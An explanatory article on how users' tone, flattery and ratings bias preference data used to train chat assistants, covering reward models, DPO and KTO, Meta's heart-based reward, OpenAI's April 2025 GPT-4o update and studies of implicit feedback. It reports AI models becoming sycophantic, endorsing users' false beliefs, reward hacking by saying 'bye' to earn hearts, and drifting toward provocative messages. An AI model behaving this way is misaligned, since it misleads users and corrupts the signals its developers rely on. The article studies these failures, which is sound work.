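# How user feedback and conversational tone contaminate preference training data

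## What preference training data records, and where a user's tone can enter it

Preference data records which answers people, or AI judges standing in for people, rated higher. Developers of chat assistants use it to train language models to give answers like the higher-rated ones. The practice goes back to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. Developers rely on these ratings because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can tell a better answer from a worse one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats preference data as a proxy for wishes that no one can specify directly.

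One reason preference labels can be poor proxies for answer quality is that raters may be pleased, annoyed or polite, or may want someone to agree with them. Contamination here means any influence of tone or mood that makes a label reflect something other than the quality of the answer. In machine learning, the word more often refers to test questions leaking into training data, which is a separate problem. Conversational tone means the sentiment, politeness, warmth, hostility or flattery in a message, as distinct from what the message asks or states.

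### From an answer to a training signal

Preference training starts from a model that can already hold a conversation, because developers have trained it to predict text and then fine-tuned it on examples of good answers. They give it a prompt, which is all the input the model receives before it answers, including any earlier messages from both sides of the conversation. The model writes one or more answers, and somebody attaches a label.

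Traditionally, a paid rater sees two answers and marks which one they prefer, often on a graded scale. An early Anthropic interface offered eight steps, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Lambert notes that the developers reduced these ratings to a choice between the two answers before training, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. He also points out that the "chosen" answer only has to be better than the alternative, so both may be wrong.

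Ordinary users supply labels too. They give explicit feedback when they choose the better of two answers or click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single one. Implicit feedback is a judgement inferred from the user's next message, such as thanks, a complaint or a rephrased request. These messages do carry information. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) attributes most negative feedback to unsatisfactory answers. However, training on the feedback improved results on MTBench, a common test of chat ability, but not on a harder benchmark.

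From the labels the developer trains a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer and r(x, y) for the score. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

In this model, the probability that a judge prefers the first answer depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when the first answer scores one point higher, and 88% when it scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The formula doesn't include the judge's reason for choosing, so training raises the score of an answer chosen for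 its warm opening exactly as it would if the judge had chosen it for accuracy.

The last step trains the language model itself, here called the policy, which is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. A penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model keeps the policy from changing too much in pursuit of a high score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this cycle for ChatGPT, which combines several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. An April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

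When a program can check an answer, such as a mathematical proof or a piece of code, developers can use the result as the reward, so a rater's mood doesn't affect it. The problem arises in the many conversations where no such check exists.

### Training on labels without a separate reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. The method, DPO, raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, both relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. It takes larger steps on pairs that the policy currently ranks the opposite way from the label. This makes sense when the label is right, but if a rater's mood has reversed the label, DPO pushes the policy strongly away from a correct ranking.

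Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *KTO*, trains a model on single answers marked desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. It makes desirable answers more probable and undesirable ones less probable, measured against a baseline. The method draws on Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people perceive gains and losses against a reference point. It suits thumbs ratings, which arrive one answer at a time. Developers can also split existing pairs, marking the chosen answer desirable and the rejected one undesirable, though Ethayarajh and colleagues call this "a naive assumption". The split turns a relative judgement into an absolute one, so when both answers are wrong, the less bad one is still marked desirable.

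In KTO, an example whose label is very hard for the policy to fit has almost no effect on the update, so the method may ignore some mislabelled data (and, as its inventors concede, some difficult data that was labelled correctly). This probably gives little protection against contamination by tone, because a pleasant wrong answer that the model wrote itself is not hard to fit.

A rater's mood also affects comparisons and single ratings differently. Adding the same amount to both scores in the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't change the probability that either answer is preferred, so a rater whose good mood makes them like everything a little more will still pick the same answer from a pair. A thumbs rating covers only one answer, so the same mood is recorded as approval of what the model wrote. Comparisons can still be affected by moods that favour one kind of answer over another.

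### Three places where tone can enter

Suppose a user tells an assistant that it is brilliant and has never let her down. She then asks whether she is right that pasta cooks faster at her mountain cabin because water boils at a higher temperature there. The assistant replies that she is exactly right and can take two minutes off the cooking time. In fact, water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, so the pasta needs longer. She thanks the assistant warmly and gives the reply a thumbs-up.

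Her tone can enter the data most directly through her reaction. If the provider trains on the thumbs-up, or has a program classify her thanks as approval, the dataset records a false answer as a good one. Her reaction was reasonable, since she has not cooked the pasta yet, did not know the physics, and enjoyed hearing that she was right. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists much the same weaknesses among the reasons why user feedback is imperfect: people rate before the consequences arrive, they cannot see everything the assistant did or got wrong, and they like validation. Some users also rate dishonestly to push a model towards harmful behaviour. Her thanks may also have been habit, in which case the label reflects politeness rather than approval of the answer.

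A developer could instead discard her reaction, take the conversation up to her question, have the model write two new answers, and show them to a paid rater with no stake in the cabin. One answer is the warm reply above, and the other tells her curtly that she has it backwards. A rater who knows the physics, or looks it up, should prefer the curt one. A rater who does neither has little to go on except the answers' manner and the user's evident belief. In that case the answer's tone enters the label, even if the developer has thrown away every thumbs rating. Real data give this worry some support. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed an existing set of human comparisons and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views.

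The compliment at the start of the conversation matters in a different way, because it is part of the prompt. Developers normally exclude earlier turns from the training loss, so the policy does not learn to write such compliments. But both the policy and the reward model take the compliment as input, so training can teach the policy habits that depend on the user's tone, such as agreeing when the user is friendly and sounds sure. The compliment may also change which answers the rater gets to compare. When Sharma and colleagues added a remark like "I really like the argument" to a request for comments, assistants frequently gave more positive feedback on the same text. If both candidate answers are agreeable and wrong, even a careful rater has no correct answer to choose.

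A prompt can convey a belief without stating it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give the example of a user who asks why "so-called experts" lie about climate change, revealing their stance through framing and tone.

The person who writes the prompt is often the person who rates the answer, so the same person supplies the flattery, the beliefs and the approval. Lambert asks whether different people should write and rate, an open question he traces to OpenAI co-founder John Schulman. Separating the roles would guard against sycophancy, but it would make long conversations impractical to collect, because someone has to keep the conversation going in real time. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the user is the rater, so the question does not arise.

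Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or flattering the user when doing so conflicts with the facts or the user's interest. Shapira and colleagues use a narrower, measurable definition. For a set of prompts that each convey a false belief, A(x, y) is 1 if answer y to prompt x endorses the belief and 0 if it does not. A policy's sycophancy is the average of A over those prompts and the policy's answers. They intend this to exclude competency failures, which are errors a model would make without any hint of the user's view.

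Asking the same model, in neutral words, how altitude affects cooking time could show why its pasta reply was wrong. A correct answer would suggest that the user's belief or flattery had influenced the reply, while a wrong one would suggest that the model lacked the correct information. The thumbs-up is equally harmful as training data in either case, because it marks a false, agreeable answer as good.

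### Noise, tilt and values

Some bad labels matter more than others. Random label noise consists of wrong labels that fall equally on all kinds of answer, such as those from a user whose finger slips or who is annoyed about a late train. It weakens the signal, but across many labels the errors largely offset one another. A systematic tilt consists of wrong or skewed labels that favour one kind of answer, such as the flattering one, and collecting more data of the same sort does not remove it. Annoyance can contribute to either, depending on its cause. A user who is annoyed because the assistant corrected her adds to a tilt against corrections.

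Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, put this into the Bradley-Terry framework by letting the score depend on the state s that the rater is in. The reward model then fits an average over states:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = average over s of σ(r(x, y₁ | s) − r(x, y₂ | s))

If raters' states vary independently around a stable preference, they behave like noise. If some states are persistently common and push judgements in the same direction, averaging doesn't remove the resulting bias, even when every rater judges alone. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis about paid annotators under strain, with an audit plan but no measurements yet. Their algebra also applies to users who share a liking for agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that optimisation can then increase the bias under stated conditions.

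A label applies to one answer, which is only a single piece of behaviour. A model's values are what it consistently endorses, refuses and prioritises, as an observer infers them from its behaviour across many prompts. (Lambert warns that "value" also means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning, and that papers do not always keep the two senses apart.) The pasta reply alone is not evidence of the model's values. If the same model also confirmed a false tax rule and praised a hopeless business plan, for curt users as well as charming ones, an observer could fairly infer that it ranks approval above accuracy. If it only used more exclamation marks after training, that would show a change in its manner, not its values.

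### When a message reaches the weights

A kind or rude message can change a model's next answer, but only as input. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output, stay fixed during a conversation. Some products, such as ChatGPT with its memory feature, carry notes from one conversation into the next. These notes are added to the prompt as text and do not change the weights, though OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases.

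A model's weights change in separate rounds of training. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly the first year after its May 2024 launch. Williams and colleagues ran a simplified version of this cycle with simulated users. They collected conversations with the current model, selected those with especially positive or negative feedback, trained on them with KTO, replaced the old model with the new one, and repeated the process. The pasta conversation can affect the weights only if the provider keeps it, turns the thumbs-up or the thanks into a label, lets it through any filters, and gives the resulting signal some influence alongside the others.

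Ratings can influence which model people get even if no one trains on them. Before a launch, OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A more ingratiating candidate could do well in such a test.

Outsiders can see very little of this selection. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released its full human preference data along with how it was collected, and the balance between human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown.

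## Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal

Most answers never receive a rating. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that users of Meta's AI chatbot leave a Love reaction (a heart) on about one message in a thousand. Users choose whether to rate and which answers to rate. Anthropic suspects that users of its assistant Claude are more likely to rate conversations that are notably helpful or notably bad, and that the users who leave ratings may not resemble the rest.

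### What a click allows the developer to do

ChatGPT users can opt out of having OpenAI train on their conversations. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* as of August 2026. OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products by default, but API customers can opt in, for example by giving feedback in the Playground testing tool.

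Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user allows it, and it has a separate policy for chats that users rate. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, it stores the whole conversation when a user gives a thumbs rating, keeps it for up to five years, separates it from the user's ID, and may use it for research and training. Business customers can also open their chats to training by rating them. In December 2024, when Anthropic did not train on customers' data by default, Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) already listed a thumbs click among the cases in which it could. Google keeps reviewed feedback from its Gemini Notebook tool for up to three years and may use it to develop machine-learning technology, but it exempts Workspace accounts for businesses and schools, according to *What happens when you send feedback*.

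These terms allow a company to train on a rated conversation, but users can't tell whether it uses the rating as a label, uses the text alone, or uses neither. The terms also affect what the data contains, because people who have opted out of training contribute mainly the conversations they cared enough to rate.

### How Meta turned hearts into a reward

No user has rated the answers a model writes during training, so developers pool clicks from many users and train a reward model to predict them. Han and colleagues at Meta describe this process in detail.

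Meta's researchers chose hearts over other signals because hearts were plentiful enough at Meta's scale, easy to read as positive, and associated with users returning. When hearts made up a 10 percentage point higher share of a new user's first-day feedback, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in the share of thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the share of thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for first-day chatbot use and other factors, but people who already like a product probably both leave more hearts and return more often. The figures therefore don't show that earning more hearts makes people stay, and they are even weaker evidence that the answers were good.

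The reward model, called P[Love], was a small Llama language model that read up to ten turns of a conversation plus the latest prompt and answer, and estimated the probability p of a heart. Its training minimised the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions:

loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

The label s is 1 if the user left a heart and 0 if not. No heart therefore counts as a negative label, even when the user read a correct answer and got what they needed. Han and colleagues used a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, about a hundred times the natural rate, so that the model would have enough of them to learn from.

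As with any rating of a single answer, it is hard to tell whether a user gave a heart because of the answer itself. Han and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tested part of it. They took a public set of comparisons collected by Anthropic, kept one answer from each pair at random, and trained a reward model on the single answers. It was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a model trained on the full comparisons. But these labels came from people comparing two answers to the same prompt. The test suggests that single-answer data can work when the labels are good, but it did not measure how good hearts are as labels.

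P[Love] predicted hearts well. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts, and the average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the rate of hearts Meta had seen in live tests. However, P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers. It also sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, since users rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers left such examples in and relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

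They then trained three versions of a larger Llama model. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness reward based on expert annotators' comparisons and 0.3 to the safety reward. The weight given to P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the model wrote four candidate answers, and training moved it towards the one that scored best. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

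| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, relative to weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The evidence for the smaller gain is weaker. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to almost 19%, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may have sent many.

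The rise in "bye" is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. People often left a heart as they ended a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. At the highest weight, the model said goodbye to users who weren't leaving and answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Both models trained on P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

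Most of the other visible changes were in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length hardly changed. Heart rates rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues think the signal mainly affected the model's personality, and they report no evidence that its values changed. The lower helpfulness score is a real loss, but it doesn't prove that users' hearts conflict with helpfulness, since the two rewards were generally positively correlated. Love and safety, by contrast, were negatively correlated. The researchers attribute the loss in helpfulness to limited optimisation, because optimising more for hearts left less for everything else.

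For the goodbyes, they suggest rewarding Love only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. This would address a weakness of their set-up, in which P[Love] and the helpfulness model scored answers to different prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI monitored early use for two days and by Sunday had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

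OpenAI published two explanations within days. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, published on 2 May, described the training. OpenAI said the update had combined the new thumbs signal with changes to memory and the use of fresher data, and that each change had looked beneficial on its own.

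OpenAI was less certain about what had caused the sycophancy. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed when combined with the others. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought that user ratings had probably amplified the shift, because they can favour agreeable answers.

A made-up example shows how changes that look harmless separately can go wrong together. Take the two replies about pasta at altitude, the curt correct one and the warm false one. Suppose that the primary reward gives them 1.0 and 0.6, a reward model trained on thumbs gives them 0.2 and 0.9, and the developer adds the scores with weights p and w:

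total = p × primary score + w × thumbs score

With p = 1 and w = 0, the correct reply scores higher than the false one, 1.0 to 0.6. It still scores higher if the developer adds the thumbs score at w = 0.5 (1.10 to 1.05), or if some other change cuts p to 0.8 while w stays at 0 (0.80 to 0.48). With both changes, the false reply scores higher, 0.93 to 0.90. A developer who tested the two changes separately would have seen the correct reply score higher each time. OpenAI has not said what its real weights were, so this example shows only that its explanation is possible.

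It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. The first post described them as an established way of teaching models OpenAI's principles, while the second called them an additional reward signal in this update. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had collected the ratings for years but seemed to be using them this way for the first time. Both posts could be correct if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently.

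OpenAI's checks before launch also failed to stop the problem. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests, which compare versions on live users, seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching related problems. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

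The favourable A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings. If people tend to approve of agreement, that bias affects the training and the test in the same direction, so the test is unlikely to reveal it. The testers' doubts came from a different kind of judgement. Han and colleagues also recommend P[Love] as a check before release, but only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mostly measure positive tone.

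OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight, let some users volunteer to try models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In the first post, it had also said it was revising how it used feedback, to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI did not promise in either post to stop using thumbs ratings as a reward. It still considered them useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

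The episode does not prove that thumbs ratings make models sycophantic, though it is sometimes treated as proof. The rollback removed all the changes at once, so the return to normal behaviour does not establish which one was responsible. A training run with everything except the thumbs signal would have helped, but neither post reports one. Experiments with simulated users, such as those of Williams and colleagues, can isolate the effect of feedback, but they are less realistic.

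### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

Real ratings can at least show which conversations people approve of. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied this in conversations with Claude. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", or signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They classify the potential to distort a user's view of reality as moderate if the assistant endorses a questionable belief and severe if it confirms a delusion. For values and actions, the classification depends largely on how much the user leaves to the assistant, for example by regularly asking whether they are a good person or what they should do.

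The main analysis covered 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe potential for reality distortion, the most common of the three, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, and the usual mechanism was sycophantic validation. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

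For the ratings, the researchers used a different sample of 563,612 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On a set of conversations that people had also graded, the second model's grade was within one level of the human grade more than 95% of the time. This standard is lenient on a four-level scale, since a mild case graded as moderate still counts as agreement.

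The thumbs positivity rate, the share of all thumbs ratings that were thumbs-up, was 79.8% over the whole sample. The rate was higher than this baseline in conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion. The researchers show the exact rates only in a chart.

The pattern changed when conversations showed signs of actual harm. Ratings fell well below the baseline when users appeared to have acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. This is partly built into the measure, because the signs of harm include statements of regret, and people who regret following advice are unlikely to click thumbs-up. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, however, still rated their conversations above the baseline, presumably because they had not yet discovered that the beliefs were false.

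Ratings from volunteers can't establish that users prefer to be misled, because the positivity rate depends on who clicks as well as on who is satisfied. Suppose users are happy with 500 out of 1,000 conversations. If 20% of the happy users click thumbs-up and 5% of the unhappy ones click thumbs-down, there will be 100 positive ratings and 25 negative ones, a positivity rate of 80%. If only 4% of the unhappy users clicked, the rate would be 83% with no change in satisfaction.

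Timing could also account for some of the difference. The monthly positivity rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. Conversations with such potential therefore come disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. Even if they were rated like everything else in their month, their positivity rate could exceed the overall baseline by up to four percentage points. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject domain, but they do not describe a similar check for time.

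The same trends complicate another result in the paper. For mental health and psychology, disempowerment potential was higher in months when the topic made up more of the rated conversations, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development, the correlation was −0.92. With only about 14 monthly figures, two quantities that are both rising will be highly correlated whether or not one influences the other. The researchers also note that these correlations could arise even if users disliked disempowerment in every domain, as long as they disliked it more in some than in others.

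For training, it matters whether the answer caused the higher rating or the person and the topic would have produced it anyway. If people who discuss their relationships give more thumbs-up whatever the assistant writes, a reward model that captures this correctly adds the same amount to the score of every possible answer, and the policy learns nothing from it. The ratings in this study apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. A reward model lacks that information too, so it can wrongly credit the answer. In Meta's case, the hearts had much to do with people saying goodbye, but training with P[Love] as a reward still made the model say "bye" more often.

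Sharma, McCain and colleagues therefore also directly tested a reward model, which they call a preference model and describe as trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. They had Claude write 3,600 conversations ending in a message that invited a disempowering reply, and kept the 360 that most reliably drew one from a model instructed to be validating and directive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, without those instructions. The researchers used best-of-N sampling, which takes N replies and keeps the one the preference model scores highest, so a larger N means stronger selection. If the preference model tended to score disempowering replies higher, they should have become more common among the selected replies as N grew.

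Disempowering replies did not become substantially more common or much rarer. On these prompts, the preference model neither strongly encouraged nor discouraged disempowerment, so it did not reproduce the tilt that the raw ratings suggest. But the prompts were artificial, and the researchers found that the model they used to grade the replies was inconsistent and sometimes graded replies differently when there was no apparent difference between them.

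Some of the cases are debatable. In one, a tired user who has not eaten by one in the afternoon and has a report due at five asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply tells the user to stop, eat whatever is quickest and then work for 45 minutes. The other also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their own situation best and asks what sounds doable. The preference model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge would choose the first reply about 73% of the time. The researchers count the first reply as the disempowering one, but a careful rater thinking only of the user's interest might well have chosen it.

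## Praise, thanks and complaints read as labels

Users who never click a rating button often react in writing, and developers can turn those reactions into labels. A classifier, now usually a language model with written instructions, reads the conversation and marks each new user message as praise for the previous answer, criticism of it, or neither. The developer applies that label to the answer, then trains the policy, for example with KTO, to make praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely.

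### Five kinds of reaction

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted users' reactions into one positive type and four negative ones. To see how common each type was, one author read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. Removing the offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained a total of 101 reactions.

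| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat or rephrase | "Actually, I wanted..." | 37 |
| Point out an error and correct it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Point out an error without correcting it | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Positive feedback | "Thank you!" | 9 |

Requests for clarification fit awkwardly among the negative types. Don-Yehiya and colleagues regard them as mild criticism of an answer that was heading in the right direction. But their instructions to the classifier give "Are you sure?" as an example, and a user may well ask that after a correct answer that surprised them.

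The classifier, an open language model called Mixtral, marked 134 passages as feedback. Only 58 matched the human annotations, so more than half were wrong. It also missed about four in ten of the real reactions. Some of the errors were debatable, and among the matches it never mistook praise for a complaint. When the researchers instead asked it to rate user satisfaction from 1 to 5, without describing the types of feedback, it marked 693 passages and none matched.

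The method produced about 174,000 examples from the whole collection, with roughly 15 complaints for every instance of praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't find this imbalance surprising, because correcting the model may get the user a better answer, while thanking it has less practical use.

The researchers fine-tuned three models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the fine-tuned models to the originals in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the originals had only learned to predict text, so training on almost any chat data would have helped. With GPT-4 as the judge, the largest model beat its original 78% of the time when trained on praised answers and 75% of the time when trained on randomly chosen conversations. Knowing which answers users had praised therefore added little. Further training with KTO on both praise and corrections raised the 78% to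 79%.

### Sentiment as a reward in earlier chatbots

Researchers used the tone of users' replies as a reward before ChatGPT existed. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 small chatbots online and collected about 14,000 exchanges. They computed rewards from signals such as how positive people's replies sounded, how long people kept chatting and how many times they wrote "ha". They also rewarded the chatbot for asking questions.

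One chatbot trained without a KL penalty learned to write in barely coherent English, asking a question every turn and making every message as long as possible. Chatbots trained with the penalty wrote realistic sentences but became more cheerful, polite and supportive. They drew more positive reactions than the model they started from, but people did not rate their conversation as better.

The results were worse in a follow-up, *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), by Jaques, Shen and colleagues. Eighty online workers rated chatbots on five seven-point scales, such as fluency and empathy. The starting model scored 16.0 out of 35 in total, and the best of the main trained chatbots scored 12.2, even though it drew more positive reactions than the starting model. The trained chatbots repeated themselves more, possibly because they had settled on the few kinds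 of conversation that earned high rewards in a small dataset.

The team also trained eight chatbots on one reward each. The chatbot rewarded for its own positive tone drew the most positive reactions of the eight but received the lowest quality rating. Jaques and colleagues nevertheless argue that users' sentiment is a more practical signal than upvotes and downvotes, since people vote too rarely. The study's ratings support this only weakly, as the chatbot trained on users' sentiment scored 14.4 in total and the one trained on votes scored 14.5, with a margin of error of about 2 points on each.

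In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) compared several signals using 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had released publicly. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict whether a message would get the desired kind of reply. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate messages, and the classifier chose one.

Crowdworkers compared BlenderBot's usual messages with messages chosen to get replies of at least 20 words, and the chosen messages won 12 percentage points more often than they lost. For messages chosen to get joyful replies, the margin was 9.5 points. Choosing messages likely to get any reply raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5% and of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%, perhaps because provoked users keep typing. Choosing messages likely to get joyful replies instead lowered those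 shares to 8.5% and 6%.

Joy looks like the better signal on these figures, but it mislabels some good answers. A message counted as good only if the user's reply sounded joyful and had at least five words. A message was therefore labelled bad if the user replied only "Thank you!", or if a bereaved user replied sadly to kind words from the chatbot. Pang and colleagues warn that a chatbot that sends fewer controversial messages might also avoid serious subjects such as social injustice, though they did not test this.

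They also tried to predict whether a user would react with anger or disgust, but the classifier was right only about 55% of the time. This could be because anger often came from something outside the conversation, or because the classifier was too weak for the task.

### What users praise

Praise is also rare in conversations with newer assistants. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat, whose users received free access to GPT models in return for sharing their conversations. Feedback made up more than half of these messages, and most of it was negative. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale, using GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. Only 1.25% were labelled as praise, compared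 with 26.5% as renewed attempts with feedback.

Praise is hard to detect reliably because it is rare. Suppose 1.25% of messages are praise, and a classifier finds 80% of them while mislabelling 1% of all other messages as praise. Because there are so many other messages, about half of the messages it labels as praise will not be praise.

Real classifiers do worse than this. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini instructions with worked examples and asked it to label messages as praise, complaint or neither. It was right 60% of the time on short excerpts and 55% on full conversations. In the full conversations, only 26% of the messages it labelled as praise were praise, and it found 32% of the real cases. Those percentages are rough because they may rest on few messages (8 correct labels out of 31 would give 26%). With the instructions written by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, 70% of the praise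 labels were right, but only 30% of all messages were labelled correctly. When two of the researchers labelled the same conversations, they agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.74 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

Liu and colleagues then used automatic labels to study which kinds of request lead to praise. From each collection they took 1,000 prompts whose answers had drawn praise, 1,000 whose answers had drawn complaints and 1,000 at random. An automatic scoring tool rated the prompts that led to praise as slightly more toxic. When the researchers read some of them, they found that users tended to praise a model for complying with requests it should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the praised conversations were jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk a model out of its safety rules. Some users praised the model to encourage it to do something harmful. Such praise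 is meant to influence the next answer, so it is weak evidence of the last one's quality.

The difference in toxicity was small, and a classifier that often mislabels praise selected the prompts. The results also depend on who the users are. Many people came to the LMSYS site to test models, and prompts that led to praise there scored lower on a quality rubric than random ones (0.18 against 0.31). In WildChat, prompts that led to praise scored slightly higher than random ones (0.33 against 0.31), perhaps because users were praising good answers to demanding requests.

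Refusals explain few of the complaints. They made up less than 3% of the answers in every group and were about as common before praise as before complaints. Even so, a complaint about a justified refusal is a harmful label, and *WildReward* (2026) includes a step to correct such labels.

### Why thanks is a poor measure of quality

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) separates liking an answer from showing it. It deals with actions such as copying or sharing an answer, and writes the observed reaction as a product:

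Y = Y* × T

Here Y* is 1 if the user likes the answer and 0 if not, and T is 1 if the user gives feedback and 0 if not. As with Meta's hearts, a missing reaction (Y = 0) does not necessarily mean the user disliked the answer.

Differences in how often satisfied users give praise can reverse the ranking of two answers to the same question. Suppose 60% of users like a chatty answer and 10% of them praise it, while 90% like a dry, accurate answer and 2% of them praise it. The chatty answer gets praise from 6% of all users and the dry one from 1.8%. A reward model trained to predict praise would score the chatty answer higher, even though fewer users liked it.

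Thanks are even less reliable. The formula assumes that nobody reacts positively to an answer they dislike, but people also say thanks to end a conversation or soften a request. One user in Liu and colleagues' data wrote "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which combines praise with a sign that the answer was incomplete.

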